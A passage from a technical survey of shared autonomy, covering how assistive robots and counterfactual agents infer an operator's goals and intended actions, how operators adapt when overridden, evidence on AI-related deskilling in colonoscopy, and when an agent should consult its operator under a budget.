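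The weight usually depends on the software's confidence in the predicted goal. One measure of confidence from the 2012 paper is max(0, 1 − d/D), where d is the distance to that goal and D is a cutoff. With a cutoff of 20 cm, the confidence is 50% at a distance of 10 cm and zero at 20 cm or more. If the weight follows this measure, an operator who starts 50 cm from the cup gets no help for the first 30 cm.

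In the 2012 paper, eight people moved their arms to make a robot grasp one of two objects. Dragan and Srinivasa conclude that strong assistance is preferable when the task is hard, but that opinions are divided when it is easy. They suggest this explains why earlier studies disagreed about whether people like autonomous robots. In the 2013 article, they add that the weight should also depend on the robot's confidence in itself and in the user, and on who the user is.

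Blending can turn two good commands into a bad one. Suppose a pillar one metre wide stands two metres in front of a robot. The operator steers 20 degrees to the left, and the software, having found an equally good route on the other side, steers 20 degrees to the right. Either command would avoid the pillar, but with equal weights the robot drives straight into it. If we treat the robot as a point, it has to turn at least 14 degrees to get past, so any weight on the operator's command between about 15% and 85% leads to a collision.

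Trautman (2015), in *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments*, traces the problem to blending keeping only one plan for each party. His alternative considers many possible paths for the operator, the robot and everything moving around them, and selects the most probable combination. That probability includes an agreement term, exp(−(h − r)²/2γ), where h is the operator's path, r is the robot's path and γ determines how closely the two have to match. At the pillar, the robot's possible paths include one on each side, and the robot goes left because that path agrees with the operator's. Trautman proves that blending is the special case in which the operator and the robot each have only one possible path, allowing for some random variation in the robot's.

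A simpler remedy is to blend the commands but ignore any that look unsafe. Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, gives a thought experiment in which this fails. A remote operator steers a robot straight at a crowd waiting for a lift, because she has heard that the lift is coming and knows the people are about to move. The safety rule discards her command, and the robot ends up stuck between the wall and the people entering the lift. Her command was evidence about the world as well as about her goal, and the rule ignored it in a case where she had information the robot lacked.

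Javdani and colleagues avoid the problem in principle, because their software evaluates the movement that will actually take place. But the version they tested could have hit the pillar too, because it adds the robot's correction to the operator's command and its cost function doesn't include obstacles.

### Do people work better with this help?

Javdani and colleagues compared hindsight optimization with blending in a study of ten people, all with experience in robotics. Each participant used two joysticks to make a robot arm grasp a canteen, a block and a cup, once with each method. They finished faster with hindsight optimization and moved the joysticks less. Yet they felt more in control with blending and tended to prefer it, with an average answer of 2.9 on a scale from 1 for blending to 7 for hindsight optimization. With so few participants, this preference was not statistically significant.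 One user admitted being a little faster with hindsight optimization but disliked the feeling that the robot had "a mind of its own".

In their next study, *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization for Teleoperation and Teaming* (2017), Javdani, Admoni and colleagues used an arm that was harder to control, a commercially sold assistive arm called the Kinova Mico. Its hand can move along three axes and rotate about three, but the joystick controls only two of these six motions at a time, so the user has to keep switching modes. Twenty-three able-bodied people tried to position a fork above one of three bites of food, and the robot then speared the bite automatically. They tried four methods, five times each: steering alone, blending, hindsight optimization, and a fully autonomous robot that chose a bite for itself.

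With hindsight optimization, the 22 participants in the analysis succeeded more often and finished faster than with blending or steering alone, and eight of them never had to switch modes. The participants also ranked it above blending, the opposite of the tendency in the grasping study. Blending was not significantly better than steering alone in success rate, time or number of mode switches.

Blending failed here because the software had low confidence in its prediction of the goal for 69% of the time. It took 29.4 seconds on average to reach the confidence it needed to start helping. By then the users had done the hardest part, turning the fork to point downwards. Hindsight optimization could help with that turn from the start, since the fork has to point downwards whichever bite the user wants.

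The autonomous robot was the fastest. On average, people still preferred steering the robot themselves to being fed autonomously, but the difference in preference was not significant. One participant complained that the autonomous robot "did not account for the marshmallow I wanted".

The same inference works when the person and the robot act separately. In another experiment from the 2017 paper, 28 people tied ribbons around four boxes while a robot stamped them with a marker. The robot used each person's hand movements to predict which box they would go to next, so that it could go to a different one. People spent less time idle or too close to the robot's arm than they did with either a robot that waited for a confident prediction or one that followed a fixed order. The results for total completion time were mixed, because the waiting robot could use a faster motion planner once it had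 a confident prediction.

### Learning what the input means from reward

All these methods need a list of goals and a model of how people pursue them. Hindsight optimization also needs to know how the machine responds to commands. In *Shared Autonomy via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) tried to do without all three. In their method, the software adds the user's command to its other observations, and a neural network learns from experience how good each possible action is. They call the user the pilot and the software the copilot.

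The network estimates Q(s, x′, x), the quantity in the augmented Bellman equation. Unlike a table, it can handle states that never repeat exactly, such as the position and speed of an aircraft.

The copilot learns from two kinds of reward. A fixed formula rewards it at every moment for things any pilot would want, such as flying slowly and staying level. At the end of each attempt, it receives a large positive or negative reward for success or failure, which may come from a person pressing a button. Without this feedback, the copilot couldn't determine whether it had landed in the right place. The feedback also means the method doesn't have to assume that people steer towards their goals. If a pilot consistently pushed the stick the wrong way, the network could learn to interpret her commands correctly.

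A counterfactual agent would now execute the action with the highest value. Reddy and colleagues don't always do this, because a pilot learns to fly by seeing the results of her own commands, and her input may get worse if the copilot keeps replacing it. Their copilot discards the actions with low values and executes whichever of the remaining ones is closest to her command. An action x survives if

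Q(x) − Q_min ≥ (1 − α) · (Q_max − Q_min),

where Q_max and Q_min are the values of the best and worst actions in the current situation, and the tolerance α lies between 0 and 1. (Their formula is the same, written in terms of values from which they have already subtracted Q_min.)

This example uses made-up values for a spacecraft with two side thrusters and a main engine. The pilot commands it to steer left with the engine off.

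| Action | Value Q | Q − Q_min | Parts that match her command |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, engine on | −10 | 10 | 0 of 2 |
| Left, engine on | −13 | 7 | 1 of 2 |
| Right, engine on | −14 | 6 | 0 of 2 |
| No steering, engine off | −17 | 3 | 1 of 2 |
| Left, engine off | −19 | 1 | 2 of 2 |
| Right, engine off | −20 | 0 | 1 of 2 |

With α = 0.6, an action needs a score of at least 0.4 × 10 = 4 in the third column. The three actions with the engine on qualify. Of these, steering left is closest to her command, so the copilot steers left as she wanted but also fires the engine. With α = 0.2, the minimum score is 8 and only the best action qualifies.

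At α = 0, the copilot always executes the best action, so the operator's command can influence the flight only as evidence about her goal, as it does for the counterfactual agent. At α = 1, every action is allowed, so the copilot executes exactly what she commands.

Subtracting Q_min is necessary because values can be negative. Without it, the limit in the example would be 0.4 × (−10) = −4, which even the best action would not reach. But the subtraction also makes the rule depend on the worst available action, so one disastrous option can make every other mistake meet the limit. If steering right with the engine off had a value of −110 instead of −20, her command would score 91 against a limit of 40, and the copilot would carry it out unchanged.

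### Simulated pilots

Reddy and colleagues first tested the copilot on Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player has to land a spacecraft between two flags. The pilot can see the flags but the copilot can't. The simulated pilots had different weaknesses:

- The laggy pilot flies well but often repeats her previous action when she should change it.
- The noisy pilot flies well but sometimes presses the wrong key.
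- The sensor pilot only fires the side thruster that pushes the craft towards the flags, and ignores gravity.

| Pilot | Lands alone | Crashes alone | Lands with copilot | Crashes with copilot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laggy | 15% | 75% | 29% | 19% |
| Noisy | 15% | 70% | 24% | 16% |
| Sensor | 0% | 100% | 6% | 65% |
| None (copilot alone) | n/a | n/a | 3% | 16% |

The copilot prevented far more crashes than it added successful landings. Many flights must have ended without either, for instance because time ran out.

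These results alone don't show that the copilot had learned what the commands meant. When the tolerance is high, the pilot's own steering takes the craft towards the flags, and the copilot only has to keep it from crashing. Reddy and colleagues ran a second test that separates the two explanations better, pairing copilots with pilots they hadn't trained with. The table shows each pair's successful landings in 100 attempts.

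| Copilot trained with | Sensor pilot | Laggy pilot | Noisy pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2% | 29% | 4% |
| Sensor pilot | 46% | 31% | 23% |
| Laggy pilot | 0% | 31% | 23% |
| Noisy pilot | 10% | 38% | 21% |

A copilot that had trained alone helped the laggy pilot about as much as one that had trained with her. It had never received a command during training, so it can't have learned to interpret one. The sensor pilot is different. She needed a copilot that had learned her habits, and she did best with α = 0, where her commands could affect the flight only as evidence of where the flags were. (Her 46% here is much higher than the 6% in the first table. Reddy and colleagues adjusted the reward to help her in some runs, which may explain it.)

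They also tested whether explicit goal inference still helped. For the laggy pilot, whose behaviour is close to the standard model of a person pursuing a goal, a copilot that inferred the landing site by Bayes' rule did better than one that received only her raw commands. They advise using a model of the user if a roughly correct one exists.

### Human pilots

Twelve people then played Lunar Lander, 30 times alone and 30 times with a copilot that had trained by itself before adapting to them. The game was too hard for most people, so Reddy and colleagues strengthened the spacecraft's legs. They set α to 0.6, and to 0 whenever the player wasn't pressing a key.

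Every participant landed more often and crashed less often with the copilot than without it. With its help, each also landed more often than the copilot did alone, but crashed more often. The participants generally found the copilot helpful, especially for avoiding crashes, but somewhat inconsistent, and they thought it slowed the descent too much in order to keep the craft steady.

In the last test, four people each flew a real drone 20 times alone and 20 times with the copilot. They had to land it on a pad with its camera pointing at one of four objects, such as a red chair or a door. The copilot knew where the pad was but not which object the pilot had to film. All four pilots did much better with its help, though Reddy and colleagues call the evidence "mainly anecdotal" because there were so few participants.

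The drone test also provides little evidence about inferring goals from input, because its tolerance setting effectively made the pilot and copilot take turns. The tolerance was 1 while the pilot was pressing a key and 0 otherwise. Pilots turned the drone until the camera faced the right object and then let go, and the copilot flew to the pad. It could do this without inferring which object the pilot had in mind, as long as it didn't turn the camera away again.

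### Commands from brain signals

With a brain-computer interface, the software has to infer the operator's command as well as the goal, whereas a joystick transmits the command exactly. *Multiagent Copilot Approach for Shared Autonomy* (Phang and Hirata, 2023) used scalp recordings of electrical activity from healthy volunteers who imagined moving their left hand, right hand, left foot or right foot. Each imagined movement stood for a direction in a simple computer game where a player moves around a grid and collects targets.

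The software decodes every recording in two ways and combines the results with the choice of a reinforcement learning agent. If the two decoders agree, the player moves in the direction they indicate. If they disagree and the agent's choice matches one of them, the player moves in that direction. For example, if one decoder outputs "left", the other outputs "up", and the agent chooses "up", the player moves up. If the agent's choice matches neither, the software averages the decoders' probabilities. A separate network, called the blocker, then checks the move and substitutes the agent's choice if the move looks dangerous.

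In one version of the game, some targets were invisible to the agent and worth ten times as much as the others. The combined system collected more of the invisible targets than the agent did alone. It also reached more targets overall and failed less often than control by brain signals alone.

This system uses the agent's knowledge of the game as evidence about what the person meant, which is the reverse of using her command as evidence about her goal. This should help when the person and the agent are pursuing the same target. When she is pursuing a target the agent can't observe, the tie-breaking rule favours the agent's target. The recordings came from people responding to prompts on a screen, not playing the game. They never saw their commands carried out or overruled, so the study can't show how well people would work with such a copilot.

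Navigation research still uses blending. *Robot Trajectron V2* (2025), for example, divides shared control into estimating the user's intention, planning, and blending the resulting commands. It describes the main difficulty in planning as coordinating with users who may do one of several quite different things, which is the situation in Trautman's examples.

### Goals missing from the list

Bayes' rule divides all the probability among the goals on the list, so a goal that isn't listed gets none, whatever the operator does. If she is reaching for a spoon to the left of the cup and the list contains only the cup and the canteen, two pushes to the left will still give the cup a probability of 97%. The software then helps her towards the wrong object.

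Even a command that makes no sense for either goal can increase the model's confidence in one of them. Suppose the operator pulls the hand backwards. Under the model, somebody who wants the cup does this 2% of the time and somebody who wants the canteen does it 1% of the time. The odds in favour of the cup therefore double, even though she probably wants neither.

The software can detect this if it also checks how well its best explanation fits the user's input. Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, designed a robot that hands back control when none of its known goals explains the input well. It then watches her complete the task, learns the new goal and adds it to the list. They report that in a case study and a user study, the method did better than earlier ones when the goal was missing from the list and still worked well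 when it wasn't. The check is limited early in a movement, though, because the first pushes towards the spoon look just like pushes towards the cup, so the fit is good until her path begins to diverge.

An operator who changes her mind causes a similar problem. Javdani and colleagues assume that the goal stays fixed during a task. In the example with the cup and the canteen, each push to the left multiplies the odds in favour of the cup by six, and each push to the right divides them by six. After ten pushes to the left, she would need eleven to the right before the canteen became the more likely goal. If the software instead allows a 1% chance that she changes her mind between commands, three pushes to the right are enough, however long she has been pushing left.

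### When users resist the help

In Javdani and colleagues' grasping study, some participants who preferred blending spent much of their time pushing against the robot. The robot seemed to be taking a different route from theirs, and for at least one of them it would have done so even if it had been given the correct target object. Inferring the goal is therefore not enough if the operator also cares about the route.

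Others let the robot steer and touched the joystick only to correct it. This also conflicts with the model, which assumes that people steer as if they had no help. A small joystick movement may mean something different when a person is only making corrections than when they are steering.

The problem was more persistent in the feeding study. The robot's camera sometimes misjudged the position of a bite slightly, and users tried to correct the fork. The software had identified the bite they wanted, but it treated its estimate of the bite's position as exact, so it kept moving the fork back to the wrong place. Some users managed to overcome this. Their corrections were evidence that the camera was wrong, but the model couldn't use this evidence because it represented uncertainty only about the goal. Javdani and colleagues suggest that the robot should detect such struggles and reduce its assistance.

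## Obtaining intended actions, and how operators change when overridden

People steer differently when a machine is helping them, as users did in the feeding study when they fought the robot over the position of the fork. This is a problem for every method described so far, because they all rely on x′, what the operator would do without interference, but the agent can only measure what she does while working with an agent that interferes.

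### Intercepting, asking and decoding

The agent can read the operator's control signal before it reaches the machine. The signal may be the angle of a joystick, the turn of a steering wheel or an order typed into a hospital's prescribing software. Sensors measure such signals almost exactly, and the only delay is the time the agent needs to choose its own action. If that takes a tenth of a second, a car at 108 km/h travels three metres, and Skalnes's assumption that road conditions stay the same between the driver's decision and the computer's has to hold over that distance.

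Errors arise mainly because the signal doesn't always express a decision. A pilot may press the wrong key, or do nothing because she is waiting to see what the machine does. In the feeding study, Javdani and colleagues noticed that many participants gave little input until the robot had brought the fork near the food, and only then used the joystick to show which bite they wanted. An agent that recorded their early inactivity as an intention to stay still would have been wrong. Total joystick input also fell with every increase in the robot's autonomy, so an agent that helps more has less input from which to infer the operator's intentions.

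For slower decisions, the agent can ask the operator what she intends to do. A physician enters her prescription, and the software records it before showing its own choice. This takes seconds or minutes, which is acceptable in a clinic but too slow for driving. Her answer may differ from what she would do if it determined the treatment, and being asked may make her think harder than usual. Asking for a decision first is an example of what psychologists call "cognitive forcing", which means making people reason for themselves before they accept a suggestion. It may improve her decisions, but old records of her unprompted decisions are then a less reliable guide to what her answers predict.

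The third way is to infer the intention from the operator's body. An eye tracker records where she is looking, and people usually look at an object shortly before they reach for it. At a distance of 60 cm, an error of one degree moves the estimated point by about a centimetre. More seriously, people also look at things they want to avoid.

Electrodes on the skin can detect activity in a muscle some tens of milliseconds before the limb moves. They give less warning than gaze but measure something closer to the action. The signal is harder to interpret when the operator tenses opposing muscles at once (co-contraction). According to *Affective Shared Autonomy* (2026), a study of people controlling a robot remotely with both hands, this can happen when the assistant takes more or less control without the operator realizing it, and it lasts until they adapt.

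Brain signals are the least reliable of these sources for most people. Phang and Hirata decoded each imagined movement as one of four directions, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. In recordings where each movement took one second, the decoder was right 94% of the time for one volunteer and 29% for another. In recordings where each took three seconds, it averaged 32%. At that accuracy, if errors are spread evenly, a decoded "left" raises the probability that the person meant left from 25% to only 32%. Phang and Hirata also cite an estimate that 15–30% of people can't produce brain signals that such an interface can use.

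### Advice that comes first

The operator must form her intention before she sees the agent's choice. Otherwise her answer may contain the agent's own opinion.

Suppose the physician in the medical simulation sees a proposal from the software first. For patients with a low corticosteroid level, the software always proposes no drug, and half of the time she simply goes along with it. On her own, she would have prescribed the drug for half of these patients, so for a quarter of them she says "no drug" instead of "drug". An agent that does the opposite of what she says gives this quarter the drug, and only 25% of them are healthy, compared with 85% of the rest. Overall, 0.75 × 85% + 0.25 × 25% = 70% of the patients with a low level are healthy. If she always went along with the proposal, the rate would be 55%, which the agent can achieve without asking her.

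Research on medical images suggests that this influence is real. In colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera, and AI software can mark possible polyps on her screen. Levartovsky and Kopylov (2025), in a letter to a medical journal, describe an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which endoscopists with AI assistance moved their eyes less during the inspection and mistook normal tissue for polyps more often. Because the marks appear while the doctor is still looking, the software cannot record her unaided judgement.

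Hiding the agent's choice until the operator has answered prevents her from copying it, but she still knows it is coming. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment on breast X-rays in which doctors detected significantly less when they expected support from AI. That experiment involved searching an image, and the effect on a choice between treatments could be larger or smaller.

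### Intentions predicted from the agent's own data

An obvious way to spare the operator's time is to train a model to predict her decisions and use its predictions as x′. This adds nothing if the model sees only what the agent already sees. If x̂ is a prediction computed from the state s, with or without some random noise, then

E[Y_x | s, x̂] = E[Y_x | s].

In the medical simulation, predicting the physician's choice from the corticosteroid level alone is no more accurate than a coin toss, and acting against that prediction gives patients with low levels a 55% chance of health.

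A more accurate model would not help either. If a doctor gives a drug to 95% of patients with certain measurements, a model that always predicts "drug" for them is 95% accurate, but it misses the cases where her decision may reflect something the measurements don't show.

The model can be useful if it has evidence from the person that the agent lacks, such as her gaze. Her intentions at earlier visits also qualify if the hidden factor persists.

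Some decoders mix the two kinds of data. In Phang and Hirata's system, the agent's choice breaks the tie when the two brain-signal decoders disagree. They calculated that the system improved decoding accuracy by about 11 percentage points on average if the agent and the person always agreed, and by about 5 if they never did. Their formula counts a command as correctly decoded if either decoder was right, even when the system could have picked the wrong one, so the real gain may be smaller.

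It may be sensible for a decoder to use the agent's choice when guessing an unclear command, but the guess is then no longer independent evidence of what the person intended. Suppose the agent's data make it four times as likely that the person wants to go left as right, and her brain signal alone favours left by two to one. Together they give odds of 8 to 1, or an 89% probability of left. If the decoder has already included the agent's odds and the agent applies them again, the odds become 32 to 1, or 97%. To avoid this, a designer can store the odds from the signal alone and combine them with the agent's odds only once.

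### An operator whose choices change

In Zhang and Bareinboim's model, the operator's decision rule does not depend on how often the agent has overruled her. Bareinboim and colleagues also keep the rule the same when a counterfactual policy takes over. A physician in these models therefore prescribes the same way even after the agent has overruled her a thousand times.

A real physician might not. Suppose she inverts a share q of her intentions, saying "drug" when she would once have said "no drug" and the reverse, and that these cases are spread evenly among her patients. At a low corticosteroid level, an agent that goes on opposing her achieves a success rate of

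0.85 × (1 − q) + 0.25 × q = 0.85 − 0.6q.

| Share of intentions inverted | Healthy if the agent opposes her | Healthy if the agent follows her |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 85% | 25% |
| 10% | 79% | 31% |
| 25% | 70% | 40% |
| 50% | 55% | 55% |
| 75% | 40% | 70% |
| 100% | 25% | 85% |

At q = 50%, the agent does no better with her answers than without them. Above 50%, they become useful again, but only to an agent that has noticed the change and now follows her. An agent that keeps opposing her does worse than if it had ignored her. The same formula applies if she is consistent but a decoder misreads a share q of her answers.

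She has a good reason to invert her answers. She and the agent both want the patient to recover, but she believes in her own prescription. If she wants her patient to get the drug and knows that the agent always reverses her, she can say "no drug". If the agent notices and starts to follow her, she can go back to saying what she thinks. Once she knows which fixed rule the agent uses, she can get her way, and then 25% of low-level patients are healthy. The agent can prevent this only by making its choice independent of her answer, in which case 55% are healthy.

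The physician's answers may also invert because she notices that patients do well when the agent reverses her, and begins to prescribe what they need. At first the agent can't distinguish this from strategic reporting, because the answers and outcomes look the same. Once the agent starts to follow her, a physician who has learned from the outcomes will keep giving good answers, while a strategic one will switch back to her earlier answers.

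If the operator merely stops trying, the damage is smaller. When she answers by tossing a coin, she still gives her old answer half of the time, so if she does this in half of all cases, q is 25% and the success rate is 70%. Even if she tosses a coin every time, the agent does as well as it would without her, although it wastes her time.

### How people adapt to correction

*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (2024) compares professional tennis umpires' calls before and after tournaments introduced Hawk-Eye review, in which ball-tracking cameras can overturn a call. After statistical adjustment, umpires called 42.8% of balls in without review and 49.0% with it. Mistakes on balls that landed just out rose by about 14.5 percentage points relative to mistakes on balls that landed just in. This is consistent with a change in how sure umpires needed to be before calling a ball out, rather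 than a general loss of skill.

The umpires made these calls before seeing the camera recordings, so the cameras' advice can't have influenced the calls. The possibility of correction was enough to change what a call of "in" implied about where the ball had landed. An agent that still used averages from before the change would misinterpret such a call.

People who share control of a robot also adjust to it. In *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* (2025), 24 people used a robot arm to grasp objects. Giving the robot more autonomy weakened their sense of agency, the feeling that they were causing its movements. People who feel less responsible for a movement may put less care into their commands, but a weaker sense of agency alone does not show that their commands are less informative.

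*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) describes a robot that estimates both the user's goal and her adaptability, meaning how likely she is to switch to another goal in response to the robot's actions. If she seems adaptable, the robot heads for the goal it rates as better so that she will follow. Otherwise, it goes along with her goal to keep her trust. When an adaptable user starts steering towards the robot's goal, she may simply have given in. Her new commands are not independent evidence of what she had wanted all along, because the robot's actions influenced them.

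Robots can also learn to get in the user's way less. The robot in *SARI* (2022) learns from repeated interactions with a person and returns control when it doesn't recognize the task. In a user study with three known tasks, it reduced how much of the time people had to give input and how much of the time the robot acted against their input. The counterfactual agent in the medical simulation would act against the physician's input at every visit, so experience with robots that mostly try to do what the user wants is weak evidence of how she would respond to it.

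Short experiments are also likely to end before people have finished adapting. *Affective Shared Autonomy* reports that its laboratory trials were too short for the system and the participants to adapt fully to each other, and that varying assistance felt mildly unpredictable early on. An agent that learned what a user's intentions predict from such a first session alone could be wrong about the same user a week later.

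### Do operators lose skill?

Budzyń and colleagues studied 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres that introduced AI for detecting polyps in late 2021. The centres then used the software on some days and not on others. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. They measured the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma (a growth that can turn into cancer) or a cancer. The rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5).

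Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who work with AI come to rely on it and are less motivated and attentive without it. But their study was observational, and other things changed too. Poland suspended its screening programme in January 2022, so the centres could take more patients from their waiting lists. The total number of colonoscopies, with and without AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, argues that the heavier workload could explain the lower detection rate. He also doubts that doctors who averaged more than 27 years' experience could lose skill in three months, and suggests they may have changed their habits instead.

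Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, thinks the two groups of patients probably still differed after statistical adjustment. She also notes that the study lacks data on how long doctors spent examining the bowel while withdrawing the instrument, which can strongly affect how much they find.

Another of the study's figures is consistent with this doubt. In the second period, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of the examinations they did with AI, which is also below the original 28.4%, although the difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. The AI may have only partly made up for a decline in the doctors' attention. It is equally possible that something about the patients or the workload lowered detection whether or not the doctors used AI.

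*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) reports a Norwegian trial that found no loss of skill. The trial followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. It counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

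| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Neither group's rate after the AI differed significantly from its rate before. For the inexperienced doctors, most of the apparent gain disappears once the analysis accounts for which doctor did each examination. The three doctors with the lowest initial rates did 299 of the group's 678 examinations before the AI but 56 of 476 after it, which raised the group's average.

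The two studies contradict each other less than their conclusions suggest. For the experienced Norwegian doctors, the confidence interval for the odds of finding a polyp extends down to 0.76 times the original odds, which would correspond to a fall from 28% to about 23%. That is almost as large as the fall in Poland. The trial therefore makes a large loss of skill less likely but doesn't rule it out.

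Other results are more favourable. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, report better quality measures in later colonoscopies by doctors who had trained with AI, but the study is retrospective and covers only six endoscopists. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial on a study by Okumura and colleagues, calls long-term learning with AI "a reassuring signal".

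This software points things out while the doctor works, so she can leave part of the search to it, but it never overrules her. With a counterfactual agent, she has to decide for herself every time, which might preserve her skill better. But if the agent always reverses her decision, she never sees how patients do on the treatment she would have chosen, so she gets less of the feedback people normally learn from.

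The detection rate also measures the operator's skill, whereas the agent needs the information in the operator's intended actions. An endoscopist who misses a growth gives the agent no sign that it is there, so losing skill here also means losing information. The physician in the medical simulation always picks the worse treatment, so she has no skill to lose in the ordinary sense, but her answers would still become less useful to the agent if she stopped noticing her patients' mood and finances.

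### Remedies and their limits

To detect changes in an operator, the agent has to monitor outcomes as well as how often she intends each action. Tracking only the frequency of each action is simplest, but it would fail in the medical simulation. The physician prescribes the drug for half of the low-level patients, and if she inverted her answers for a random quarter of them, the share would still be half. If she inverts 10% of her answers, the success rate falls from 85% to 79%, and it takes about 140 low-level visits for a fall of this size to reach twice its standard error. If she inverts 25%, about 23 visits are enough.

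Success can also fall because the patients are sicker, the same difficulty critics found in the Polish study. Continued randomization helps separate the two explanations. Suppose the agent follows the physician on a random 5% of visits and opposes her on the rest. At first, opposing her succeeds 60 percentage points more often than following her. If she inverts a quarter of her answers, the difference shrinks to 30 points. If the patients are sicker but her answers mean what they used to, both success rates fall and the difference may stay about the same. Randomizing this way lowers overall success by 3 points because 5% of patients get a treatment that the agent expects to be worse for them, which many hospitals would find hard to justify.

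Old data become misleading once the operator has changed. Suppose the agent has 1,000 records of opposing her after a given answer, with an average success rate of 85%, and she then starts to invert every answer. The average takes another 1,000 records to fall to 55%, or 50 if the agent uses only the latest 100. But using only 100 records raises the standard error of the average from 1.1 to 3.6 percentage points, and discards useful data whenever she hasn't changed. The agent should also discard records by age, because if it follows her on only 5% of visits, its latest 100 records of following her go back 19 times as far as its latest 100 of opposing her.

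To preserve skill, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in a letter responding to the Polish study, recommend regular periods of work or simulation without AI. They also want hospitals to audit doctors' performance with and without AI separately, so that good results with AI can't hide a decline in unaided performance. Colonoscopy without AI is normal care, but in the medical simulation, working without AI would mean giving real patients the physician's own prescriptions, so she would have to practise on simulated patients.

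The agent can also let some intentions stand even when it expects them to be wrong, so that the operator sees their results and has a reason to keep trying. For example, if letting 10% of her prescriptions stand reduces the share she inverts from 25% to 5%, the success rate at a low level rises from 70% to about 77%, even counting the prescriptions the agent expected to be wrong.

It doesn't remove the incentive to mislead the agent, however. If a physician wants the drug for her patient, and the agent follows 10% of her answers and reverses the rest, she gets the drug 10% of the time by saying so and 90% of the time by saying the opposite. Honesty serves her purpose only if the agent follows at least half of her answers, and when it follows exactly half, the success rate is back to 55%. For the agent to benefit from honest answers, she must accept that reversing them helps her patients.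 The outcomes might persuade her of that, but they might also persuade her to prescribe differently, and the agent would then have to relearn what her intentions predict.

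## How often the agent should consult the operator

Consulting the operator takes up her time even if her answers stay informative. In their 2018 abstract, Zhang and Bareinboim describe a trade-off between autonomy and optimality. An agent that never asks leaves the operator free, but one that always asks can earn the most reward. They assume that autonomy is preferable when it doesn't reduce reward. When it does, the designer has to decide which questions are worth asking.

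### The value of one consultation

The agent has to decide whether to ask before it knows the answer, so it must average over the answers the operator might give. For a single decision in state s, the value of a consultation is

Σ P(x′ | s) · max_x E[Y_x | s, x′] − max_x E[Y_x | s].

The first term is the expected reward of the agent's best choice when it has the operator's answer, and the second is the expected reward of its best choice without the answer. As before, the difference is never negative, and it is zero when the same action is best whatever the operator intends.

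In the medical simulation, knowing the physician's intention raises the chance of health by 30 percentage points in both states, from 55% to 85% at a low corticosteroid level and from 45% to 75% at a high one. In the stockroom, a consultation raises the chance of a profit by only 8 points, from 82% to 90%. In the clinic where treatment 0 is never worse than treatment 1, a consultation has no benefit.

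If every question carries a fixed penalty, the agent should ask whenever the penalty is below this value. At a penalty of 0.10, it should always consult the physician and never the stockroom manager. To set the penalty, the hospital has to consider what else the physician could do with her time. If each answer takes her two minutes, an hour of answers produces 30 × 0.30 = 9 extra healthy visits. If she could do more good than that by seeing other patients, the agent should not consult her.

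For a sequence of decisions, the designer replaces the immediate reward with the long-term total Q. This slightly lowers the value of a consultation in the medical simulation, because an agent that asks gets today's treatment right but gives up the chance to choose the treatment that makes a low level more likely next time. Based on the printed tables, a consultation is worth about 0.29 at a low level and 0.27 at a high one. If the penalty for each consultation is 0.28, the agent should ask only about patients with a low level.

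### Choosing when to ask under a budget

A hospital may find it easier to limit the physician's workload than to put a price on her answers. Zhang and Bareinboim therefore designed a hybrid agent with a consultation budget δ. At each step, the agent observes the state and chooses a mode. In autonomous mode (a = 0), it picks an action from the state alone. In consulting mode (a = 1), it also sees the physician's intended action, x′. As an example of a budget, Bareinboim and colleagues describe a self-driving car that may ask for the driver's input during at most 10% of the expected driving time.

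To find the best policy, Zhang and Bareinboim start from a linear program, which maximizes a weighted sum of unknowns subject to constraints on other weighted sums of them. Each unknown φ(s, x′, x, a) is a discounted visit frequency, the expected number of steps at which the state is s, the operator intends x′, the agent executes x and the mode is a, with later steps counting for less. The medical simulation has two levels, two intentions, two treatments and two modes, so there are 16 unknowns. With a discount factor of 0.99, they add up to 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100.

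The program maximizes the total discounted reward, Σ R(s, x′, x) · φ(s, x′, x, a). The frequencies φ can't be negative, and they must fit the environment's dynamics: the agent's visits to each pair (s, x′) must equal the probability of starting there plus γ times the visits that lead there from other pairs. The agent then computes its policy from the best frequencies. For example, if it is in consulting mode on 10 visits with a given s and x′ and gives the drug on 8 of them, the policy is to give the drug 80% of the time in that situation.

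The hybrid agent needs three more constraints:

- Consulting mode may take up at most a share δ of all discounted visits. With δ = 0.1, that is 10 of the 100.
- In autonomous mode, the share of visits on which the agent executes each action must be the same whatever the operator intends. Otherwise the agent could use x′ for free.
- In each state, the share of visits on which the agent consults must also be the same whatever the operator intends. Otherwise the agent could peek at x′ when deciding whether to ask.

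Peeking would defeat the purpose of the budget. Suppose an agent with δ = 0.5 consulted the physician about a low-level patient exactly when she intended to give the drug. It could then infer that she intended no drug for the others and give them the drug without asking. It would reach the full 85% success rate with half of the consultations, while an agent that can't peek reaches 70%.

Discounting visits also makes a question next year use less of the budget than one today. Bareinboim and colleagues first define the budget as a limit on how often the agent consults in the long run, but their program uses the discounted share. If states where the agent needs advice become more common over time, the agent could stay within the discounted limit and still exceed the long-run one.

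### Why the budget makes planning harder

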